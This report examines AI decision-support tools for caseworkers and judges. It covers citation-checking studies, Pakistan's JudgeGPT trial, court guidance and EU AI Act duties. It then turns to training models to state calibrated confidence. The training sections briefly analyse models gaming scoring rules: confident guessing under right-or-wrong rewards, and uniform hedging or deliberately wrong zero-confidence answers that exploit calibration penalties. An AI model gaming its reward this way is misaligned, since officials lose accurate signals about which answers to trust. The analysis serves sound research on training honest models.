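Most people rarely check the sources a chatbot gives them, at least when little is at stake. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 volunteers asked a chatbot their own questions. They checked citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people using ChatGPT hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, and that the rates were no higher for the other systems studied.

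Checking only a few answers may be enough if people pick the ones most likely to be wrong. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people had less trust in the answers they checked, perhaps because they opened the citations when something looked wrong. But if 15 of 100 answers contained errors, a caseworker who checked ten at random would find only one or two of them on average.

The evidence that citations raise trust is stronger. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search results to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. References increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, and did so equally whether the links were valid or invalid. Ding and colleagues also found that citations raised trust, but trust was lower with random citations than with relevant ones, so some volunteers noticed the difference.

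*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured reliance rather than trust, and its results were more encouraging. Sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers and increased appropriate reliance on right ones. The researchers don't expect junk or broken links to have this benefit. The findings are compatible because people benefit from reading a good source, but any source reassures them if they don't read it. An unreliable citation can therefore be worse for an agency than none.

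None of these studies recorded which sources officials open. The Quebec judges had to verify everything the tools produced, and each session began with a reminder to do so. In the final survey, 9 of the 19 judges who responded agreed that the answers needed significant verification, and 4 disagreed. The judges mostly used the tools to revise and translate text, which may explain why some saw less need to check.

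Officials know more than these volunteers and answer for their mistakes, but they have less time. Liu and colleagues cite several lawyers who did not check AI-generated citations, despite the risk of sanctions, and blamed a lack of time. Extra information on the screen can reduce checking further. The medical volunteers who saw scored steps opened fewer links.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

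Another way to make people think about an answer is to have them commit to their own first. In a 2021 experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs meant to make people think, including one that showed the AI's suggestion only after they had made an initial decision. Together, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so staff preferences would again be a poor guide to choosing a design.

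The child welfare teams in Douglas County also reached a view before they opened the risk score, and the score then rarely changed their decisions. Deciding first can therefore protect officials from bad advice but also make them ignore good advice.

It also shows the official which answers to check, namely the ones where the two disagree. This is more useful to an official who knows the subject well. Suppose a chatbot gets 85 of 100 answers right, and that it and the official make mistakes independently and never give the same wrong answer. An official who is right 90% of the time would disagree with it on about 24 answers, including all 15 of its errors. One who is right 49% of the time, like the unaided caseworkers in Los Angeles, would disagree on about 58. Checking those would take more than twice as long and find the same 15 errors. In practice, the two often get the same hard questions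 wrong, sometimes with the same wrong answer, so some errors would go unnoticed.

Deciding first therefore suits a judge ruling on a familiar question better than a caseworker who turns to the chatbot because the programme is new. It also suits summaries, because someone who already knows the file is more likely to notice that a point is missing. Some asylum decision-makers, for example, used the summary to refresh their memory of a case.

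### A statement for a court clerk

Suppose a clerk asks an AI research tool whether a tenant who was in hospital can still file an answer to an eviction claim after the deadline. The tool could attach this invented statement to its reply:

> A tenant can file late if the judge finds good cause (Rule 12(b), full text below). I suggest first checking my claim that a hospital stay counts as good cause, because it rests on one 2014 decision about a different deadline (paragraph 18 of the decision is below). I searched state statutes, statewide court rules and published appeal decisions up to 1 December 2026, and found no contrary decision. I did not search this court's local rules, unpublished decisions or the case file.

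The line about what the tool didn't search shows a gap that citations can't. The clerk probably has the local rules on hand and can look there for a stricter deadline. The software should fill in both search lines from its own log, because a model asked to describe its search may list sources it never opened.

"Check first" directs the clerk to the claim with the weakest link to its source. It takes a minute or two to read one paragraph and consider whether a ruling about another deadline applies here. A second model could help choose the claim, as in Demir's experiment, but the choice should also depend on the consequences of an error. A doubtful claim that could lead to the tenant losing their home should be checked before an equally doubtful one about the filing fee.

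The line could have a similar drawback to the red shading in the medical experiment if clerks take it to mean that everything else is safe. When several claims are weak, the tool should list them all or recommend asking a lawyer.

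## Telling officials which tasks the system suits

The sources in the clerk's statement help officials with an answer they already have. Officials also need guidance, before they ask anything, on which tasks to bring to the system and which to do another way. A benefits agency might encourage caseworkers to use the chatbot to find the manual's page on medical deductions or to rewrite a letter in plain language, but tell them not to ask it whether a particular client qualifies.

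A task suits the system if the system usually does it well and the official can easily spot a mistake. A judge who asks the system to correct a paragraph's grammar can compare the result with the original in a minute, but one who asks a general question about bail law has to research the law to know whether the answer is right.

Suppose that 20% of answers to general legal questions contain a serious error and judges miss half of those errors, while 5% of grammar edits change the meaning and judges miss a fifth of those. In 100 requests of each kind, judges would miss ten errors in the legal answers and one in the edits. Guidance on which tasks suit the system can therefore reduce the number of missed errors even if the system cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. But judges still need answers to their legal questions, so the guidance should also include where to find them.

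### A trial with 1,559 judges

The best evidence on this kind of guidance comes from Pakistan, where trial courts had about 1.86 million pending cases in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report on an experiment with JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built with the country's judiciary. About half of Pakistan's trial judges, from 118 district courts, volunteered, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups.

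| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The groups are unequal because demand for the tool was high and the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains judges, asked for more places on the targeted course.

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. Its answers have footnotes that link to the sources. Its hidden instructions describe an assistant for a judge "in all of his/her work" and tell it to cite only cases it has been given. The instructions don't distinguish suitable tasks from risky ones, so judges had to learn the difference from the course.

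The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute Zoom lectures over three weeks, in the evening after court. The instructors explained how language models work, showed helpful and problematic answers, and warned about bias and invented citations. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and repeatedly checked the results against sources. The instructors recommended improving and summarising text as valuable, low-risk uses. They warned that open questions, which aren't tied to a specific law or precedent, are especially likely to produce invented answers.

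The general course also had six lectures. It covered legal research tools, machine learning and the biases of AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

### How training changed what judges asked

Judges with targeted training used JudgeGPT much more than judges with general training, averaging about 56 logins and 212 prompts compared with ten logins and 25 prompts. Part of that gap is probably because they had the tool for longer. Most of them got it in 2024, while the second group got it only in February 2025. But forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each and the others fewer than 50, which fits the researchers' summary of a fourfold difference.

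Homework explains some of the rest, since the targeted course had five assignments that required AI. But the gap kept widening long after the three-week course ended, so homework can't explain all of it.

The chat logs show what judges wanted from the tool. The table gives the average across the 805 judges whose conversations the researchers classified.

| Request | Share of a judge's conversations |
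|---|---|
| General questions about the law | 40% |
| Improving existing text | 17% |
| Writing new text | 15% |
| Finding statutes or cases | 12% |
| Suggesting how to decide a case | 8% |
| Summarising a document or answering questions about it | 4% |
| Other, including translation and personal use | 5% |

The targeted course led judges to use the system more for improving and summarising text, and less for general legal questions, than general training did. Most of these 805 judges had taken the targeted course, which warned against general legal questions, but those were still the most common request, evidently because judges needed quick answers.

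In about a fifth of prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to do a central part of their job, such as choosing the outcome, supplying the reasoning or writing an order with little input. One judge described two brothers' dispute over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Targeted training seems to have encouraged judges to reach their own decision first and then ask JudgeGPT to put it into words.

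### The rise in resolved cases

Mehmood and colleagues also estimate that JudgeGPT with targeted training raised the number of resolved cases by 6.3%. They had court records for districts but not for individual judges, so they compared districts by the share of judges in the first training group, which started in March 2024. The median share was about 20%. Their model predicts 9,239 more resolved cases a year if that share rose from zero to 100%, so the estimated effect in the median district is

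0.20 × 9,239 ≈ 1,848 extra cases

An average district resolved about 29,200 cases a year, and 1,848 is 6.3% of that.

The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time, but there are reasons to doubt its size. If the trained fifth of judges resolved all the extra cases, and judges had similar workloads, each trained judge would have had to resolve about 32% more cases. That is a lot for a tool they prompted about five times a week. The national total also rose by 50% in 2024, after large swings in earlier years, and the researchers had to separate JudgeGPT's effect from whatever caused that rise.

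The order in which volunteers trained was random, but the number of volunteers in each district was not, so districts with many keen judges might have improved anyway. However, the researchers found no significant differences between districts beforehand. The paper's summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, which can't exceed 1. This may only be a labelling mistake, but the 6.3% depends on that measure.

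The figure also can't show how much of the gain came from the course, because the judges who received JudgeGPT with general training started in February 2025, after the period the court records cover.

Appeals didn't increase. On average, parties appealed about 19 of every 1,000 resolved cases, and greater exposure to the trained judges was estimated to reduce that rate by less than 1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A large rise would have suggested that judges were deciding cases carelessly.

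### Whether the rulings were right

A stable appeal rate doesn't show that individual rulings were correct. Someone who loses a case may lack the money or time to appeal, or may not notice that the judge relied on a mistaken answer. The researchers can't yet tell how often higher courts overturned the decisions, because appeals in Pakistan can take years.

The researchers did examine the quality of written opinions. GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers reviewed 90 pairs, and their ratings agreed with the model's about 71% of the time and with each other's 73% of the time.

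The difference is statistically weak, and the comparison covered clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. An opinion can do well on all three and still reach the wrong result. The judges submitted the opinions as part of the course, so the opinions may not be typical of their work. According to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University, the researchers don't report how often JudgeGPT hallucinated.

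The most important open question for designers is whether JudgeGPT could have given the guidance itself. People provided all of it, through homework, technical support and nine hours of lectures. No group in the trial saw the same advice on the screen, so nobody knows whether a sentence under the text box would have changed what judges asked.

A tool could give the advice while officials are using it, which is a better time than during a lecture. Software can sort requests by type, as the researchers did with the chat logs. When a judge typed a general legal question, JudgeGPT could prompt the judge to specify the statute, or offer to search for cases instead of answering from memory. But a short message can't replace practice, which also helped the judges in the trial learn.

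### What courts tell judges

Courts agree that a person must make the decision, but they disagree about how much of the preparatory work a judge can give to AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which applies to England and Wales, permits AI that supports judicial decision-making without replacing it. In *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, Rose (2026) reports that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools with web access disabled.

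The English judiciary has piloted AI for summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies, document analysis and writing in accessible language. A judge with an unusual request needs more specific advice than that list. Separate guidance gives examples of uses and risks, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) notes that the guidance also applies to clerks and judicial assistants. The first version of the guidance, from December 2023, recommended against using chatbots for legal analysis or for research that the judge couldn't verify independently.

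Quebec's 2026 guidelines go further and bar judges from using AI for legal reasoning or to assess evidence. The rule is firm, but its boundary is not always clear. In the Superior Court of Québec's pilot, judges could use AI tools to find passages in the Civil Code, but choosing which passage governs a dispute is already part of legal reasoning. Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026) reports that 84% of the pilot's judges considered AI compatible with judging and 89% wanted to keep using it.

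The National Center for State Courts in the United States sorts uses of AI into tiers by risk. This lets a court treat the same technology differently according to the stakes, for instance by allowing AI summaries for scheduling but restricting them at sentencing. But someone has to assign each request to a tier, and a busy clerk may not stop to do it.

These approaches differ on whether a judge may use AI to apply a statute to agreed facts. Quebec's rule forbids it, the English position statement emphasizes verification, and under a tier system it would depend on the consequences.

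The best argument against a complete ban on AI legal reasoning is that models can now be very good at it. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger had been badly injured in a car accident, and the question was whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas capped the relevant damages at $250,000, while Nebraska would allow the full $750,000. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges.

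The experiment defined the correct answer in advance, but some judges who departed from it may have used discretion that the law gives them. Posner and Saran warn that a model that follows rules this strictly could endanger the rule of law if judges' departures from the rules help the law develop. The judges had the findings of fact, both sides' arguments and the full text of every cited source. Their task was much closer to answering a question about a supplied document than to answering the open questions that the Pakistani course warned against. A court could reasonably permit legal reasoning from supplied materials and still discourage general questions.

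Guidance can also cover at what point in a task to use AI. At a webinar that Law Times covered, Justice Peter Lauwers of Ontario's Court of Appeal recommended that judges do their own research first and then use AI to check it, which would save less time than starting with the AI.

A supplier that sells to several courts can't settle these disagreements with one list of permitted tasks. In Australia, each court and tribunal makes its own rules on AI, according to a speech published by the Administrative Review Tribunal. The tool would need separate guidance for each court, and someone there would have to keep it current.

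Good guidance on tasks also makes English judges' duty to verify every output more realistic, because it steers them towards output they have time to check.

### What EU law requires suppliers to explain

The EU's AI Act makes some of this guidance a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. They also include AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The Act doesn't class purely administrative court tools, such as software that anonymises judgments, as high-risk.

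The purpose of a tool therefore matters more than its technology. A chatbot that assesses claims for a benefits agency is likely to be high-risk, but the same model might not be if a charity used it only to explain the rules. The Act also exempts some tools that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, or that improve work a person has already completed. A tool that corrects the grammar of a finished judgment might be exempt, but it would be much harder to exempt JudgeGPT, which researches law and drafts reasoning.

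Article 13 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to give clear instructions for use to the organisations that deploy them. The examples below are for an imaginary tool that advises caseworkers on whether clients can claim medical deductions.

| What the instructions must cover | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Suggests whether a client can claim a deduction, for a caseworker to confirm |
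| Accuracy, and what may affect it | Right on 85% of 200 test cases, but only 64% when the client is self-employed |
| Foreseeable risks to people's rights | May suggest a refusal when the file doesn't state the client's age |
| Performance for particular groups, where appropriate | More errors for disabled clients under 60 |
| How to interpret the output, where applicable | "Not deductible" applies to this expense, not to the whole claim |
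| Measures for human oversight | The caseworker opens the cited rule before entering a refusal |

This is far more useful than "This system can make mistakes". But the supplier's duty is to inform the agency, and the caseworker may never see the instructions. The Act requires agencies to use the system according to the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. The agency still has to turn a long document into something a caseworker can use while a client waits.

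Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Awareness is a modest goal, since jurors who read the warnings required by *Loomis* made essentially the same bail decisions. The provision mentions only over-reliance. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers lost more accuracy by failing to use correct suggestions than by following incorrect ones, so a supplier that addressed only automation bias could make decisions worse.

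These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for these high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amendment's text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time. Its preamble still refers to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which include the duties on instructions and oversight.

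The amendment also weakens a more general duty on training. The original Act required suppliers and deployers of AI to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, which is easier to satisfy. The trial in Pakistan suggests that the content of training matters a great deal, since judges who took a general course on technology barely used the tool. An agency could meet the weaker duty with a course like that one.

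According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the delay doesn't cover the rule that systems interacting directly with people must generally make clear that they are AI. This is the fact officials are most likely to know already, while the accuracy figures and instructions are not required until December 2027.

### Requests beyond the intended use

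Officials will sometimes ask for help that the guidance rules out. Suppose a judge has a court-approved tool for summarising transcripts and asks it whether a witness is telling the truth. The tool could refuse, give its opinion with a warning, or help with part of the task.

Refusing to assess a witness's truthfulness keeps an unreliable opinion away from the judge. A transcript doesn't show how the witness behaved, and a witness who seems to contradict herself may be lying, frightened or poorly served by a translator. A judge who reads "probably untruthful" may also find it hard to disregard the phrase. Lauwers raised a similar concern about faked recordings, citing research that found they influence even people who know they are fake. A refusal is the only response that clearly complies with a rule like Quebec's.

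But a judge who gets a refusal can ask a public chatbot instead, which may have no court rules and may not keep the transcript confidential. In the Pakistani control group, which had no access to JudgeGPT, 55% of judges said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week. Refusals can also be too broad. A tool that declines every question containing the word "credible" won't help a judge find the passage where a lawyer challenged the witness's credibility.

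The argument for answering with a warning is that the judge is responsible for the decision and may have a good reason to ask. The judge might be preparing a training exercise or testing a conclusion already reached, and the tool can't reliably tell when this is so. Courts also disagree about permitted uses, so a tool that applied one court's rules everywhere would sometimes be wrong. Because the warning would appear only on requests like this one, judges would be less likely to ignore it than they would a standing disclaimer.

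A judge who is warned that the tool isn't designed to assess witnesses still sees its opinion that a witness is "probably untruthful". The warning doesn't indicate how much to discount that opinion, and the experiments with general warnings give little reason to expect judges to work it out.

Helping within limits means doing the parts that the judge can check. The tool might give this invented answer:

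> I can't judge whether the witness is truthful, but I can compare her statements. She told police the car was blue (page 4) and told the court it was grey (page 61). The defendant also changed his account of when he left work (pages 12 and 70). I found no passage where anyone asked either of them to explain the difference. I haven't seen the recordings or exhibits.

The judge can open all four pages in a minute or two and decide whether the differences matter. The second-to-last sentence might prompt the judge to ask a useful question while the witness is still available.

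A list of contradictions isn't neutral either, because it can make an honest witness look evasive, and the tool may overlook a passage that explains them. The tool should compare all the main witnesses in the same way and include passages that support an account as well as those that undermine it. Even then, a court could decide that selecting contradictions counts as assessing evidence. If so, the tool should offer only to find the pages on a topic the judge names.

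For most requests of this kind, helping within limits seems the best default where the court's rules permit it. The judge then has a reason to keep using the approved tool, and the system leaves out the conclusion that would be hardest to check. Refusal is better when no part of the task can be separated from the forbidden conclusion, as when a judge asks for an honesty score from 1 to 10. A warning alone is the weakest option, but it may be enough when a mistake would be minor and easy to reverse.

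The court should make this choice before judges start using the tool. Developers have general rules for how their models behave, but they can't know what each court permits. The choice can also have legal consequences, because under the AI Act an organisation that changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties, including writing instructions. A single question from a judge may not count as changing the purpose, but a court that encouraged all its judges to assess witnesses with a general chatbot would find it much harder to argue that it hadn't changed the purpose.

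## Training a model to describe its reliability

The general rules that some developers publish for their models already cover uncertainty. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. It says Claude should acknowledge when it is unsure and avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". Claude should also leave out caveats that aren't useful, and not give poor legal or medical answers out of excessive caution. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does.

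These principles are meant for every kind of user, so they leave a lot open for officials. A model that is unsure about the taxi fares could follow them by giving a percentage, asking the client's age or pointing to the manual, and a caseworker would find some of these much more useful than others. The constitution also distinguishes users, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should consider. In casework the client is a third party, but the principles don't specify how much of a caseworker's time is worth spending to avoid wrongly refusing that client a deduction. A developer has to turn such aims into examples and scores before a model can learn them.

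### Why ordinary training produces confident answers

Models that reason step by step learn partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The program usually gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know".

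In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who guess in exams. One remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and no answer scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). With a deduction of three points, that threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question so that a model can adjust to it. A benefits agency could then require more confidence before a model suggests refusing a claim than before it suggests a page to read.

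Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of responses, which can make overconfidence worse. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined collections of these ratings and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

Ulmer and colleagues describe the kind of behaviour that training can produce. When the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles in March 2025, ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, but it hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. The test can't show which part of ChatGPT's training was responsible.

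### A score that rewards honest confidence

Suppose that a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right and that the model states a confidence of *q*. The squared error, which the Brier score averages, is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the model minimises the penalty by stating *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

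Used alone, the penalty favors an answer that is certain to be wrong over one that is probably right. For a model that states its confidence honestly, the expected penalty is 0.24 if the answer has a 60% chance of being right and zero if the answer is certain to be wrong. A model could avoid the penalty by answering the taxi question with "purple" and stating 0% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding back the point for a right answer. The expected reward becomes

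*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model still does best by stating *q* = *p*. Its average reward is then *p*², which rises with accuracy, so an answer with no chance of being right, such as "purple", earns nothing. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 points on average if the model states 60%, and 0.24 if it states 95%.

Some other proper scoring rules would fail here. The logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, and it heavily penalises even an honest model for being unsure. If a developer combined it with one point for a right answer, a model that honestly stated 60% confidence would lose 0.07 points on average, so answering "purple" would score better. Damani and colleagues prove that their combination works with the squared error, and that a similar one works with any proper score whose penalties are bounded.

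### Results on trivia and mathematics

Damani and colleagues tested the reward on a small, openly available model, Qwen2.5-7B, without any human readers. They trained it on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs, which were mixed in with irrelevant paragraphs. In two-thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs. They then tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets.

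| Training | Accuracy, same kind | Calibration error (ECE) | Discrimination (AUROC) | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error (ECE) | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong score | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With the confidence penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The confidence penalty barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. On the other datasets, stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, so an agency couldn't rely on the model's percentages as stated. But the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers almost as well on those datasets as on familiar questions. That matters more to an agency, because the agency can correct the percentages with a graded sample of its own cases.

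Prompting improved calibration much less than training did. When the researchers told the model trained on the right-or-wrong score to analyse its uncertainty before stating a figure, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

In a version for mathematics, the researchers first showed the model 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects was 44%, compared with 51% without the examples. Developers who teach a model to analyse its uncertainty should therefore check that its answers are still as accurate.

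Even the trained models sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. A caseworker who asked about the taxi fares twice might see "deductible, 70%" and later "not deductible, 65%".

The method also doesn't teach a model to defer. When Damani and colleagues removed a paragraph, the correct answer stayed the same, so the model learned to lower its confidence rather than ask for the missing information. Under their formula, an answer with even a slight chance of being right gets a higher average reward than no answer, so training would need to reward deferral separately.

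*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this approach. It keeps the squared-error penalty but also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, and uses both figures in training.

### Whether the training carries over to law

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used a simpler method, without reinforcement learning, in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They asked a model each training question several times and recorded how often it gave its most frequent answer. They then used questions with known answers to estimate how often answers given with that frequency were correct, and made that accuracy the target confidence. If answers given nine times out of ten were right only 70% of the time, the target confidence would be about 70%. Finally, they fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new examples) to state its most frequent answer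 with the target confidence.

After training, the model needs only one attempt to produce a confidence figure. The method does not need access to a model's internal probabilities, and one of the two models in the study was OpenAI's commercial GPT-4.1-mini. An agency might therefore be able to use the method through a supplier's fine-tuning service.

Without the conversion to actual accuracy, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 27 percentage points larger, because the model's answers agreed with each other more often than they were right. The confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well either way. The smaller gap is a good reason for an agency to pay experts to grade its training cases.

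After GPT-4.1-mini was trained on general knowledge, school mathematics and trivia, its confidence matched its accuracy much more closely on new questions of the same kinds. On school mathematics, its calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The gains on three unfamiliar tests were smaller.

| Test | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after combined training | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after combined training |
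|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

In the combined training, the model also practised choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. A supervisor with time to check only one of two draft decisions needs this comparison. Training on single questions didn't make the model better at comparisons, and training on comparisons didn't improve its percentages. Combined training helped GPT-4.1-mini with both. Meta's Llama 3.1 gave better percentages after combined training but was worse at comparisons than after training on comparisons alone. A developer should therefore train and test a model on each form of self-description that officials will use.

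The legal results are encouraging but modest. With an AUROC of 0.66, a randomly chosen wrong answer still gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen correct one about a third of the time. The training used exam questions, school mathematics and trivia, so a model trained on benefits cases might do better on benefits questions. Accuracy didn't improve, because the method trains the model to repeat its usual answer whether or not it is correct.

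### Rewarding what a reader learns

A percentage works for a single answer, but chatbots often write paragraphs that contain several claims. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) train a model on what a reader takes away from the whole text. They call a text well calibrated if it lets readers make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions.

In the first of two training stages, a model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model summarises them with statements of confidence based on how often each claim appears. If 90% of the paragraphs name the same band as the answer to a music question, the summary expresses high confidence in that band. Fine-tuning on these summaries teaches the model to write in the same way.

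In the second stage, the model writes a paragraph, and a program that stands in for the reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. A paragraph that leads the program to put 80% on the right answer scores −0.22, and one that leads it to put 20% on it scores −1.61. The logarithmic score is safe here because an uninformative response such as "purple" would not help the program identify the right answer and would score badly.

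The researchers trained Llama 2, a small model by current standards, on trivia. Crowdworkers who read its paragraphs made better-calibrated forecasts than those who read paragraphs from a model trained only to be factually accurate, and their answers were at least as accurate. The benefit carried over to science and biomedical questions, but the researchers tested this only with simulated readers.

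All readers were told to ignore what they already knew. A caseworker knows some of the rules and can open the manual, so a simulated caseworker would have to reflect both. A developer could build one by recording whether real caseworkers, after reading an answer, enter the deduction, refuse it, open the manual or question the client.

The developer could then score each text by how many points the caseworker's decision loses. Suppose a wrong decision loses ten points, while looking up the rule loses one point and always gives the right answer. Following an answer with an 85% chance of being right loses 1.5 points on average, so the caseworker should look up the rule instead. The caseworker should follow an answer only if its chance of being right is above 90%.

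This score differs between the two imaginary systems from the beginning of the report, even though both were perfectly calibrated. With system A, which states 85% for every answer, a caseworker looks up all 100 answers, for a total of 100 points. With system B, the caseworker follows the 80 answers marked 95%, four of which are wrong, and looks up the other 20, for a total of 60 points.

A model scored only on decisions would score the same if it stated 99% instead of 92%, because the caseworker would follow the answer either way. But the exaggerated figure would mislead an office where mistakes cost twice as much, which should look up anything below 95%. It is safer to train the wording on forecasts, as Band and colleagues did, and to use the costs when choosing what the interface displays.

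### A training recipe for benefits casework

Researchers have tried parts of the following method on trivia, exam questions and similar tasks. Combining the parts and using them in casework is a proposal.

The developer would start with real local cases, and experts would have to work out the right decision in each one. Treating the agency's past decisions as correct would teach the model to repeat the agency's mistakes with confidence. Training on Michigan's fraud findings, for instance, would have rewarded a model for many accusations that the state later reversed. The developer should also set aside recent cases for testing. Few agencies could supply 20,000 graded cases, so a supplier might train on cases pooled from several agencies and use a smaller local set to correct the model's percentages.

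Next, the developer would make several versions of each file by changing or removing facts.

| Version of the taxi case | Right response |
|---|---|
| The client is 67 | Deductible |
| The client is 40 and not disabled | Not deductible |
| The file gives neither age nor disability | Defer, and ask about both |
| The age is missing, but the client is legally disabled | Deductible |
| The client is 67, but the phone number is missing | Deductible |

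The last two versions are as important as the third because, without them, a model could learn to defer whenever the file lacks an age or whenever any line is blank. Experts would need to confirm which facts are critical, perhaps starting from checklists written with the SPEC prompts.

The model would earn a point for asking about the right missing fact and lose *d* points for deferring on a complete file. The size of *d* determines how cautious the model becomes. Suppose that the model is right on 90% of complete files, always identifies the missing fact when there is one, and gets no credit for deciding an incomplete case. If it puts the chance that a critical fact is missing at *m*, a decision has a 0.9(1 − *m*) chance of being right, and under the formula from Damani and colleagues it earns the square of that. Deferring pays when

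*m* − *d*(1 − *m*) > 0.81(1 − *m*)²

With no deduction, the model scores best by deferring when *m* is above about 35%. With a one-point deduction, the threshold rises to about 57%. An agency whose claimants wait weeks for replies might choose the one-point deduction. Real models often ask for the wrong fact, which makes deferring less useful and raises the threshold further.

Officials would then help train the simulated reader. They would read a case with a draft statement, estimate the chance that the answer is right and choose what to do next. They could also rate whether they understood the statement and could act on it. Their general preference between two statements should not affect the reward, because using it could bring back the bias towards confident wording. A few hundred officials' responses would cost much less than having officials read every draft during training.

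The simulated reader can also help penalise needless hedging. The program would delete one caveat at a time and check whether the reader's forecasts get worse. If they don't, training would slightly reduce the model's reward for including that caveat. The model would soon stop adding "I can make mistakes" to every answer, but it would keep caveats such as "this assumes the client is 60 or over".

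Finally, the developer would check the stated confidence against the cases set aside and choose a few phrases to express it. Liu and Cohan found that larger models tend to distinguish several broad levels of confidence when they hedge, but don't distinguish well between individual phrases. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used its phrases fairly consistently from task to task, but its average confidence hardly varied from one phrase to another. Three or four well-separated levels, with numbers attached, would therefore be more realistic than a long list of phrases.

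### How the training can go wrong

A model can look honest most easily by hedging every answer by the same amount, and the confidence penalty discourages this only weakly. Under the formula from Damani and colleagues, system A would earn an average of 0.72 points per answer and system B 0.76, although B is far more useful to a caseworker. Doubling the penalty would widen the gap, but a model would then lose 0.08 points on average by honestly giving an answer with a 40% chance of being right, so answering "purple" would again score better. The developer should instead measure discrimination separately and reject any version that scores well only because its average confidence is right.

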